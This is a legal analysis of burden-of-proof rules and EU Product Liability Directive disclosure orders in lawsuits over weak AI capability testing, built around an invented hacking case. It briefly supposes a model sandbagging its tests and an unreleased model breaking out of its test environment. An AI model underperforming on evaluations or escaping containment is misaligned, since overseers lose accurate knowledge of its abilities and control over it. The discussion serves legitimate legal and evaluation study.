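# Burden-Shifting Presumptions and Disclosure Orders in Disputes over AI Capability Testing

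## What an elicitation dispute is and who normally has to prove it

An elicitation dispute is a legal dispute over whether an AI developer's tests should have revealed a dangerous capability in its model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. If a developer does too little of this, its test understates the model's ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. The developer may then use weaker safeguards than it otherwise would when it releases a model that can, for example, help a criminal break into computer systems. Someone harmed as a result may sue, and a regulator may open a case. Both will have difficulty proving their case because the developer holds the prompts, logs and internal memos that would show how well it tested.

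This imbalance also arises in other areas of law, which have several ways of handling it. Courts can order a party to hand over evidence. Legislatures can create presumptions, under which a court assumes one fact once the claimant proves another. American judges sometimes allow a jury to infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). Drug regulators make a manufacturer show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. No known court decision applies any of these tools to an elicitation dispute, so their effect there has to be inferred from the rules and from cases about other products.

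### How a capability test produces its score

A dangerous capability test gives a model a set of tasks that stand in for a harmful activity and counts how many it completes. For hacking, the usual format is capture the flag, in which the evaluator hides a unique string of text inside a vulnerable system and the model succeeds if it finds the string. A harness, the software around the model, gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and ends the run when the model finishes or reaches a limit. The developer then compares the share of tasks solved with a threshold, above which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

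That share depends heavily on how the tester sets up the run. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post by Stein-Perlman, describes how Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of several such choices on a single open model. The main test set was 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. With a standard harness and one attempt, the model solved 58% on average. The paper then considered an attacker with eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, worth less than $36, and no outside help. This attacker could repeat attempts, allow more rounds of interaction per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after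 each failure, fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own successes, or have it redesign its own workflow. Within that budget, the score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Rewriting the prompt helped most, but repeating attempts also brought large gains.

Those tasks were easy, and the model is now old. Stronger evidence comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular. Each organisation ran leading models on private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the increase than older ones. As an illustration,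 AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a safety threshold. AISI's samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and the findings cover only hacking. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, found similar gains in software engineering and mathematics, but not on a health benchmark, where models soon stopped improving.

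The harness also affects the score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to an outside test of its model on puzzle games because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted older history as the record grew. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. Although the puzzles don't test a dangerous capability, a claimant's lawyer could still cite the post against a developer that had used a plain harness for a safety test.

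Hacking offers a closer parallel. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag tasks. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, then ran GPT-5 in their company's automated hacking platform. It passed 79% of an internal benchmark, against 55% with the models the platform had used before, and broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW sells that platform, and it compared GPT-5 with other models rather than with GPT-5 in a plain harness, so the figures do not directly measure an elicitation gap. De Moor and Ziegler also said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. Both tests were conducted honestly, but they measured different things.

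Refusals alone can decide a test's result. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal is scored as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80%. The model scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper bound. For some other tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse.

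Fine-tuning produces some of the largest gaps. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), further training raised one open model's score on a suite of 1,507 hacking tasks from 9.75% to 51.29%, while another, which started at 54.51%, gained less than nine points. How much of this is elicitation is debatable. A developer could argue that the training taught the model something new, and that a criminal who had access only through a website could not have trained it.

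A model may also sandbag, meaning it performs below its ability, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. Giving it more attempts will not necessarily correct for this.

### The invented case

A company, the Developer, tests a new model on 50 hard intrusion tasks, using a plain harness and allowing one attempt per task. The model solves 4 tasks, or 8%. The Developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is 40%, so it releases the model without them in January 2027. Outside researchers later allow ten attempts per task, and the model solves 27, or 54%. A criminal then uses the model to break into a woman's home network, wipe her personal files and disable a medical alarm, and she is injured.

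At first sight 8% against 54% looks like proof of a careless test. Ten attempts alone could explain it. Suppose every task had an independent 8% chance of success on each attempt. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.92^10, about 43%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%.

Over 50 tasks, that comes to about 28 solved, and the outsiders saw 27. They could have gotten that result without a better prompt or harness.

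If the true average success rate is 8%, the expected score after ten attempts is at most 57%, and it reaches that only if every task has the same chance of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the ten-attempt score for any given average. For example, a model that always solved four of the tasks and never solved the other 46 would score 8% after one attempt and 8% after ten. But 4 successes in 50 single attempts narrow the true average only to between roughly 3% and 19%. An average a little above 8%, spread unevenly over the tasks, could also produce 54%. The outsiders' record of which attempts succeeded on which tasks would help an expert decide.

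Assuming each attempt has the same chance of success, the score passes 40% at the seventh attempt, so it matters how many attempts the Developer's threshold allows. If the Developer set the 40% threshold for a single attempt, then a score of 54% after ten attempts does not show that the model crossed it, and the Developer's lawyers will argue this.

### Which test the Developer ought to have run

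Both scores can be correct, so the dispute is over which test the Developer should have run before it decided on safeguards. One approach is to base the test on what a likely attacker would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of developers' published safety policies, rates them partly on whether their elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. On this approach, the number of attempts a test should allow depends on how many an attacker could realistically make. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset, such as cracking a stolen password file on the attacker's own machine, from settings where failures carry over, such as a login page that locks after several of them. Ten attempts are realistic in the first kind of setting but may not be in the second. In the invented case, the realistic number would depend largely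 on how the criminal got in. A criminal who did not care whose network it was could also treat each new house as a fresh attempt.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops climbing, and show that it has. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a less demanding approach in which testers do some basic elicitation, then look at the remaining failures and ask which of them more work would easily fix. The Developer did less than either proposal asks for. Practice does vary. The reports that Wei and colleagues surveyed allowed 10, 12 or 30 attempts on hacking tasks, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses one, four or five depending on the benchmark. The Developer could point to this variation, but it helps less than it seems to because most of those numbers are well above one.

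Cost is a weak excuse here. AISI put the average cost at around $10 for a run at its 50-million-token limit, so ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, or 500 runs, would cost about $5,000.

The Developer's best argument is that plain tests are useful for comparing models. AISI itself caps some hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, knowing that this understates what models can do, because it keeps the results measurable and comparable between models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same case for puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one built around OpenAI's own features, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. This argument supports using a plain test to compare models, but it is a much weaker defence of relying on one alone to decide that a model needs no stronger safeguards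 against criminals.

### Four links from the test to the injury

Even if a court agrees that the test was too weak, the woman has not won. Her claim has four parts, and it normally fails if any one of them fails.

1. **Weak test.** The Developer's testing fell short of what it should have done, judged by what people knew at the time of release.
2. **Missing safeguards.** A proper test would have shown a score above the threshold, and the Developer would then have added protections.
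3. **Misuse.** The criminal used this model for the break-in, and those protections would have stopped or seriously hindered it.
4. **Harm.** The break-in caused the loss of her files, the failure of the alarm and her injury.

The second link concerns what the Developer would have done if it had tested properly. Stein-Perlman doubts that companies' test results change their safeguards much in practice. But a developer could hardly use that as a defence, because it would be admitting that it ignores its own safety policy.

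The third link may well be the hardest to prove, because the criminal might have managed without AI or with another model. The Developer could point to the open models in *Feyospace-v1*, which solved between 50% and 63% of a large hacking suite after fine-tuning. It is also harder to tell how much the model contributed if the criminal was already a skilled intruder.

The type of claim determines how much of the chain the woman must prove. In negligence, she must show that the Developer was careless. In product liability, the first question is whether the product was defective, so a poor test is evidence about the product rather than the wrong itself.

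A regulator usually has less to prove. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, would ask whether the Developer had met a legal duty, such as a statutory duty to test. That involves the first link and perhaps the second, and doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A regulator can also often demand documents under its own powers, without first suing. But the usual result is a fine or an order to change something, which does not compensate the woman.

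### What it means to bear the burden of proof

The claimant in a civil case normally has to prove the facts on which the claim rests. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, an article for American lawyers, gives the traditional reason, which is that the person who sues is disturbing the natural order of things. The defendant has to prove any separate defences it raises.

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. If the woman offers no evidence about the quality of the test, the judge can decide that issue against her without weighing the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

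The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. In English and American civil cases, the fact must normally be more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in America. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A rule can lower the standard or shift the burden of proof without doing both.

Legal systems have several ways to help a claimant who cannot get the evidence. The mildest is a permissible inference, a conclusion that a judge or jury may draw from proved facts but does not have to. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one fact, the court must take a second as true unless the opponent disproves it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions* makes this distinction in statute, and also distinguishes both devices from the conclusive presumption, which no evidence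 can overturn.

Rebuttable presumptions differ in strength. In Michigan, a presumption shifts only the burden of production, according to a Michigan Courts guide for judges. An opponent who offers no contrary evidence loses the point. If the opponent does offer contrary evidence, the claimant must still persuade the court, though the court may still draw the ordinary inference from the facts she proved. American lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" or Thayer theory. Under the rival Morgan theory, the burden of persuasion shifts too, so the opponent must show that the presumed fact is probably false. A full reversal goes furthest because the defendant bears the burden of persuasion from the start, without the claimant having to prove any fact to trigger it.

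To illustrate the difference, suppose a rule treats missing test logs as a sign of inadequate testing. Suppose also that the Developer's logs are missing and the woman has no other evidence about the test.

| Rule | If the Developer offers no evidence | If all the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden, logs irrelevant | She loses the point | She loses |
| Permissible inference | The court may find the test inadequate | She loses |
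| Presumption that moves production only | The court must find it inadequate | She loses |
| Presumption that moves persuasion | The court must find it inadequate | She wins |
| Full reversal, with or without missing logs | The court must find it inadequate | She wins |

In each case, she wins only the point about the test. Even if the testing is presumed inadequate, she still has to prove the other three links, unless the rule covers them as well.

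### The records that only the Developer holds

The woman has some evidence of her own, such as her router's records, the alarm company's data and her medical file, but it bears mostly on the fourth link. For the first link, she can cite the outsiders' 54%. As the arithmetic shows, though, she cannot prove from that number alone that the Developer's test was bad.

She lacks a history of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a useful guide to what that history contains, and most of it also applies to hacking tests. Developers who follow it state which safeguards were active in each version they tested, whether the testers tried to get around them and how hard, how many items the model refused, and what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability. AISI would add the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, which only some organisations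 now publish.

A lawsuit would require more evidence than any public report provides. The full transcripts would show whether the model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it ran out of room one step from the end. Earlier drafts of the test might show that an engineer had allowed five attempts, seen a higher score and gone back to one. Internal messages might explain where the 40% came from and how many attempts it assumed. If the criminal reached the model through the Developer's own service, the Developer may also have records of that use, which would contain much of the evidence on the third link.

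Outsiders cannot always fill the gap by testing again. They generally have only the public version, with refusals switched on, and the Developer may have changed it since the break-in. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark and handed them to an older model partway through. In the invented case, an expert facing the same obstacle could not say what the January 2027 model would have done without its refusals, while the Developer could find out in an afternoon if it had kept a copy.

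## Court-ordered disclosure under the revised EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the woman may be able to get the Developer's records through a court. Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives an injured person with a plausible claim a right to relevant evidence that the defendant holds. Member states must write the directive into their own law. It replaces a 1985 directive that had no disclosure rule.

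Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The woman would therefore not have to show that the Developer tested carelessly, but she would need the test records to show what the model could do on release and which protections it lacked.

### Who can sue, whom and for what

The Directive's definition of a product includes software. Under recital 13 of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version the legislators settled that September, software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Recitals are introductory explanations that help courts interpret the rules but are not binding by themselves. The exception for free and open-source software applies only outside commercial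 activity, so a company is not exempt merely because it gives its model away.

Information is not a product under recital 13, which gives media files, e-books and the mere source code of software as examples. If the criminal only asked the model how to break into a home network and then typed the commands without further help, the Developer could argue that it had supplied only information. If the model carried out the intrusion itself through tools, the woman could reply that the software caused the damage by running, which is the danger that recital 13 describes. Often the model will have written a program that the criminal then ran, and it is unclear whether the Developer has supplied information or a product in that case.

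Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The woman's injury qualifies, and so do her wiped files if they were private, but recital 22 excludes data that she used even partly for work. She could claim the cost of a recovery service, but she may have no material loss to claim if she can restore the files from a backup for free. Neither the intrusion into her privacy nor pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property or data) triggers liability by itself. If the criminal had shut down a factory instead, its owner could not have used the Directive, though a worker hurt in the shutdown could have. A company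 can still claim indirectly, since an insurer that has paid an injured person may take over that person's claim and, presumably, the right to request disclosure.

When the manufacturer is based outside the Union, as many AI developers are, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. This makes compensation easier to collect but may not help with evidence, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and an importer may never have seen the test logs. The woman should therefore sue the Developer itself. A business that substantially modifies someone else's model outside the original maker's control and markets the result also counts as a manufacturer, and could face a similar request about its own tests.

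### Start date, older models and accidents during testing

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text first published had 9 December, which left products released on that day under neither law, because the 1985 directive covers only products released before 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date, and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026.

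The Developer's model, released in January 2027, falls under the new rules. A model that a company first offered in Europe in October 2026 stays under the old ones, even if it injures someone in 2028. A claimant under the old rules could not seek disclosure under Article 9 and might have to argue that software is a product. Lawyers used to dispute that point, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian firms.

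An older model can become a new product through a substantial modification, which can come from a software update or continuous learning. Product safety law may define what is substantial. Otherwise, under the Directive, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. Suppose the October 2026 model gets an update in 2027 that lets it work on its own for hours, and its hacking ability improves sharply. If the original risk assessment did not foresee this, the update probably makes the model a new product. The manufacturer might reply that the model already had the ability and early tests missed it. That argument could keep the model under the old law, but the manufacturer would have to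 admit under-elicitation.

The Directive applies less clearly to harm during testing, before any release. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and damages a stranger's computer. Nobody has placed the model on the market, so the claimant must show that the Developer had "put it into service", which means a first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. She could point out that the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. The Developer could answer that recital 26 concerns products such as lifts, machinery and medical devices, which are used without first being sold, and that a trial is not yet use. The Developer's answer seems stronger for a pure test than for a model that its engineers already rely on every day. If the test ran on servers outside Europe, it may not have been a use in the Union. A claimant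 who fails on this point can still sue under national negligence law, but without Article 9 disclosure.

### Where the law is in force

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and many look set to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 states, found in August that three had finished. Germany has since joined them. The Bundestag passed an act on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), the act applies from 9 December and allows courts to order companies to disclose relevant information. Austria's justice ministry published a draft in October, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent parliament a bill.

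The table combines Reed Smith's August survey with those two later changes. Other states may also have moved since August.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
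| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Northern Ireland is also due to implement the Directive but had made no significant progress by June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The delay matters to claimants because, under settled EU case law, a person cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. If the woman lived in Spain and Spain had still not transposed the Directive, she could ask the judge to interpret existing Spanish procedural rules in line with it, as far as their wording allows. She might also claim compensation from the state for its delay. The European Commission can act against a late state, but that would not get her the test logs. In September 2026, it gave governments two months to respond over several other late directives, according to The Brussels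 Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the Directive allows it, but national differences are appearing anyway. Reed Smith found that some states are writing new disclosure provisions while others rely at least partly on their existing procedural rules. Belgium's government has acknowledged that Article 9 goes further than its current law on producing documents. Finnish and Swedish drafts also soften a condition for presuming a defect.

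### From a plausible claim to an order

The claimant must already be seeking compensation in court. Article 9 leaves any national rules on pre-trial disclosure unchanged and adds none. The claimant must also present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The Directive does not define plausibility. It must mean less than proof, since a claimant who could already prove the case would hardly need the order, but a bare allegation is not enough.

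Her router records and medical file make the damage plausible. For the defect, she has the outsiders' score of 54% and the Developer's own threshold of 40%. The Developer would reply that the extra attempts alone could explain the outsiders' score. That reply might work at trial, but at this stage it partly helps her, because its strength depends on how many attempts the threshold assumed and which tasks the model solved in testing, and only the Developer's records can show this. Her evidence is weaker on the connection between the model and the break-in. If nothing on the criminal's computer or in the police file points to this model, a judge could reject the request at this first step.

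If the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This probably includes evidence stored outside the Developer's own servers. If the Developer hired an outside evaluator and has a contractual right to its results, those results are arguably at the Developer's disposal. Otherwise the claimant would have to seek them from the evaluator, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

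Some of the evidence she needs may not exist as a document. The Developer might have thousands of log files but no table of attempts per task. Under recital 42, evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, used similar language in its 2022 ruling in *PACCAR* (C-163/21). Truck buyers suing over a price-fixing cartel wanted lists of truck models, sorted by year and features, with their prices, to estimate how much they had overpaid. The manufacturers objected that they would have to draw up new documents, but the Court held that disclosure can include documents a party must create by compiling or classifying information, knowledge or data it already has. National courts must still limit the order to what is relevant, necessary and proportionate, and consider the work and cost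 it would impose.

*PACCAR* concerned the directive on damages for breaches of competition law. It is still a strong guide, because both directives deal with claimants who lack information that the defendant has, and recital 42 uses nearly the same words. If the Developer's logs record each task, attempt and result, a court could probably order the Developer to sort them into a table.

The court must next limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It must consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties. In an elicitation dispute, third parties could include other customers whose conversations are in the same logs and makers of software in which the model found weaknesses. A request for everything the Developer has written about safety would fail, since under recital 42 courts should avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information. National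 law again determines how precisely a claimant must describe each document, so the same request might succeed in some countries but not others.

### Trade secrets and answers a claimant can understand

The Developer will probably call its harness and prompts trade secrets, but CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a French law firm's analysis, states that confidentiality alone will not defeat an order for relevant evidence. Under recital 45, judges should at least be able to protect such material by restricting access to documents, limiting who attends hearings, or releasing only redacted documents and transcripts. Legal privilege separately protects lawyers' confidential advice, but Reed Smith warns that in many member states it does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers. The Developer might therefore have to disclose an email in which an in-house lawyer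 advised against running more attempts.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, shows how a conflict between disclosure and trade secrecy can be handled. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, and the agency invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that the agency must give any information it considered secret to the authority or court handling the dispute, which would then weigh both sides' interests and decide what the customer could see. It also held that EU data protection law does not allow a national rule that normally excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

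In the same ruling, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might help to explain how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

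Under Article 9, a court may order a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. CMS expects this to be a real change in France, where an independent expert has usually made the evidence understandable, because a manufacturer may now have to help the claimant make her case. In the invented case, the Developer might have to explain in plain language what one attempt consisted of, what ended it and how the staff calculated the 8%. It could also show how the score changed with the number of attempts, if it has the data, much as the Court suggested for credit scores.

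*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a weaker precedent here than *PACCAR* because it concerned the right to an explanation of an automated decision about oneself, and nobody made such a decision about the woman. It supports her on how secrets should be handled and what form an answer should take, but it does not entitle her to any test record.

### What the Developer can ask of the woman

The Developer can also ask for evidence at the woman's disposal if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter her claim. The same limits of necessity and proportionality apply.

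The defendant would probably want the claimant's router logs and settings, an expert's copy of the affected devices, the alarm's maintenance history, and her medical records from before the break-in. These could show that the criminal got in through a password she had published, or that the alarm had already failed. They could also affect her compensation, since a court may reduce it if the injured person was partly at fault. A judge should be wary of a demand for her entire computer, which may hold far more private material than the dispute requires.

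### A model disclosure request

The woman's lawyer could draft the request in these terms:

The claimant asks the court to order the Developer to disclose the following, for the model it released in January 2027 and for each earlier version that it tested for hacking ability after 1 July 2026:

1. Full transcripts of every attempt at the 50 intrusion tasks, including the model's use of tools and any error that ended the attempt.
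2. Every version of the harness used, with its prompts, tools and limits on tokens, turns and time.
3. A table, compiled from existing logs, showing for each attempt the task, date, model version, harness version, active safeguards, tokens used and result, with refusals marked.
4. Results of runs that the Developer abandoned, repeated or left out of its report, and any record of why.
5. Documents showing how the Developer chose the 40% threshold, how many attempts per task it assumed, and what objections staff or outside advisers raised.
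6. Documents describing the safeguards that the Developer would have added above the threshold, and any tests of their effect.
7. Records of the use of the model by accounts linked to the break-in.
8. A plain explanation, of at most 20 pages, of how the Developer ran the tests and calculated the 8% score.

The claimant proposes that only her lawyers and a named security expert should see unredacted transcripts and harness code.

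Disclosure of the transcripts and the table should be the easiest to justify, because they bear directly on why the model failed. The abandoned runs matter because the published 8% could be the lowest of several scores, and the woman has no other way to find out whether it is.

The Developer will probably resist the request about the threshold most strongly. It could argue that its employees' opinions are irrelevant because liability doesn't depend on fault. The woman would answer that she can't interpret the 40% without knowing how many attempts it is based on, and that the documents would show whether a higher score would have led to stronger safeguards. A judge might therefore order disclosure of documents that explain the number but refuse a general search of staff messages.

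The account records contain someone else's personal data, so a court is more likely to order their disclosure if the request is limited to accounts linked to the break-in. If the criminal ran a downloaded copy of the model on a private computer, the Developer may have no such records.

A developer that fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 faces a rebuttable presumption that its product was defective. Recital 43 leaves other sanctions to national law.

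### New tests and access to the model

Old records may not be enough. If the Developer made only one attempt per task and kept no other runs, sorting the records will not produce a reliable score for ten attempts. The woman would then want someone to rerun the test on the January 2027 model with refusals switched off.

Article 9 probably does not by itself allow a court to order a new experiment. The Developer would cite recital 42, which covers new documents made from "available evidence", and *PACCAR*, which concerned data a party already possessed. Counting successes in existing logs fits that description, but a new experiment would create new data. A ten-attempt test would cost only about $5,000, so cost is not the main obstacle.

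The woman's better argument is that the stored model is itself evidence. The Directive does not define evidence, and recital 42 says only that it "includes" documents created from available material, so physical or digital objects are not obviously excluded. If the Developer still has a copy of the January 2027 model, that copy is at its disposal, much as a faulty engine might be at a car maker's. A court could then let an expert examine the copy.

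National procedure may offer a more secure route. Section 144 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, for example, allows a judge to call in an expert and to order a party to produce an object in its possession for inspection. Whether a model counts as such an object is open to argument. If it does, the expert could run an agreed test on the Developer's own computers, so the model would not have to leave the Developer's premises. The judge would have to set the number of attempts and the harness beforehand, or the parties would dispute the new score as they now dispute the 8% and 54% scores.

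A model with refusals switched off would be harder to obtain. If the Developer already has a helpful-only version, the expert could test that. A court would probably refuse to order the Developer to train one, or to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks, because either would require the Developer to make something new. Still, the Developer might volunteer a new test if it expected a low score, and a judge might wonder why it had not volunteered one that would cost so little.

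### Objections to disclosure

Businesses fear that claimants with weak cases will sue first and then use disclosure to look for evidence. The BDI, a German industry federation, warns in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) that the reform risks abusive lawsuits, and asks for a restrictive reading of the new rules and stronger protection of trade secrets. The plausibility requirement and the ban on non-specific searches should stop the worst requests. They cannot remove the problem entirely, because a claimant who has never seen a developer's files can only describe categories of documents, as the model request does, and limit them by date, AI model and type of test.

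A developer could also disclose far too much. CMS expects this to tempt manufacturers, since a mass of documents might protect them from the presumption of defect while overwhelming the claimant. Agent transcripts suit the tactic because a single one can run to millions of tokens. The duty to present evidence in an understandable form partly addresses the problem, but a summary written by the developer may leave out the attempt that matters. The woman's expert would need both the summary table and the transcripts behind it, with a common reference number for each attempt.

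Security is the most serious objection to disclosure. A transcript of a successful intrusion may contain a working method of attack, possibly against software that people still use. It could also reveal the answers to private test tasks, making them useless for testing future models. Article 9's specific confidentiality measures apply only to trade secrets, and some of this material is not a trade secret. To protect that material, a court would have to rely on the interests of third parties, the proportionality requirement and its national rules on closed hearings.

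Redaction would solve much of the problem, because the woman can learn how many attempts the Developer allowed, what each one cost and how it ended without seeing any attack code. But an expert must read the technical details to judge whether a failed attempt was one step from success. A court could let the expert read them on an isolated computer at the Developer's premises and take away only written conclusions that the Developer has had a chance to check for dangerous content.

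## When a European court must presume a defect or a causal link

Even with the Developer's records, the woman must still prove under Article 10(1) of the Directive that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. National law sets the standard of proof. In recital 42, the European Parliament and Council justify placing this burden on claimants by pointing out that manufacturers are already liable without fault. The rest of Article 10 eases the burden with five rebuttable presumptions.

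| Provision | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | What she must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Damage and causal link |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Damage and causal link |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Little else, since she has already shown what caused the damage |
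| 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Nothing more |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever she showed to be likely | Damage, and anything not presumed |

### Why a poor test is not itself a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A test is not part of the product, and a model can be safe or dangerous however well the developer tested it. The woman should therefore describe the defect as a mismatch between the model's capabilities and its safeguards. When the Developer released the model in January 2027, it could break into home networks, but its safeguards were suited to a much weaker model.

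Lawyers would call this a design defect, because every copy of the model is as the Developer intended. According to Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, design defects are harder to establish than manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its own design. The court has to decide what safety the public at large may expect, considering all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. If the Developer had published its 40% threshold and promised stronger safeguards above it, the woman could argue that the public was entitled to expect them. Recital 32 also refers to a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

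If the Developer strengthened its safeguards in March 2027, that alone would not make the January version defective. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one came later. Rimkutė argues that a safer design can still count as supporting evidence. Proof that suitable protections were already available in January would help the woman more than proof that the Developer added them later.

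The Developer's best reply concerns another of the circumstances, the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". Under recital 46, this covers use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a network is not lawful, so the Developer could argue that its model, like a crowbar, is not defective just because someone uses it to break in. The woman could answer that the list of circumstances is open-ended, and that the Developer itself had foreseen this misuse and set a threshold for guarding against it. Unlike a crowbar's maker, the Developer could also train its product to refuse such requests. Her argument seems the better one for a model sold with safeguards against hacking, but the recital's wording does support the Developer.

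### When the Developer withholds evidence

Recital 46 describes the presumption of defect for non-disclosure as an incentive to comply with Article 9. Rimkutė reads it as shifting the burden of persuasion to the Developer.

If the Developer hands over its transcripts but withholds the runs it abandoned, that may be enough to trigger the presumption, because Article 10(2)(a) does not require a total refusal. The woman would still have to persuade the judge that the runs existed and that the disclosure order covered them.

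The presumption probably does not help if the evidence does not exist. A developer that never logged its attempts, or deleted the logs long before the lawsuit, has nothing at its disposal to disclose. The woman would then have to rely on national rules about lost or destroyed evidence.

The presumption also covers only the defect, whatever the missing evidence was about. If the Developer withholds its records of the accounts linked to the break-in, which bear on causation, the court must presume a defect even though the records might reveal little about one. Article 10(2)(a) does not let the court presume the causal link, but national procedural law may allow the judge to infer it.

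### Whether a breach of the AI Act counts

According to Rimkutė, a breach of safety law can matter in three ways. If the breach makes the product unsafe, the product is defective under Article 7(1), and the claimant needs no presumption. If the breached rule is mandatory and aims to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect under Article 10(2)(b), even without proof that the breach made the product unsafe. Safety requirements can also be one factor in the general assessment of defectiveness, even if they are not legally binding.

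The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models. If the Developer's model is in this class and testing it with only one attempt per task breached that duty, the woman would want to use the breach to trigger the presumption.

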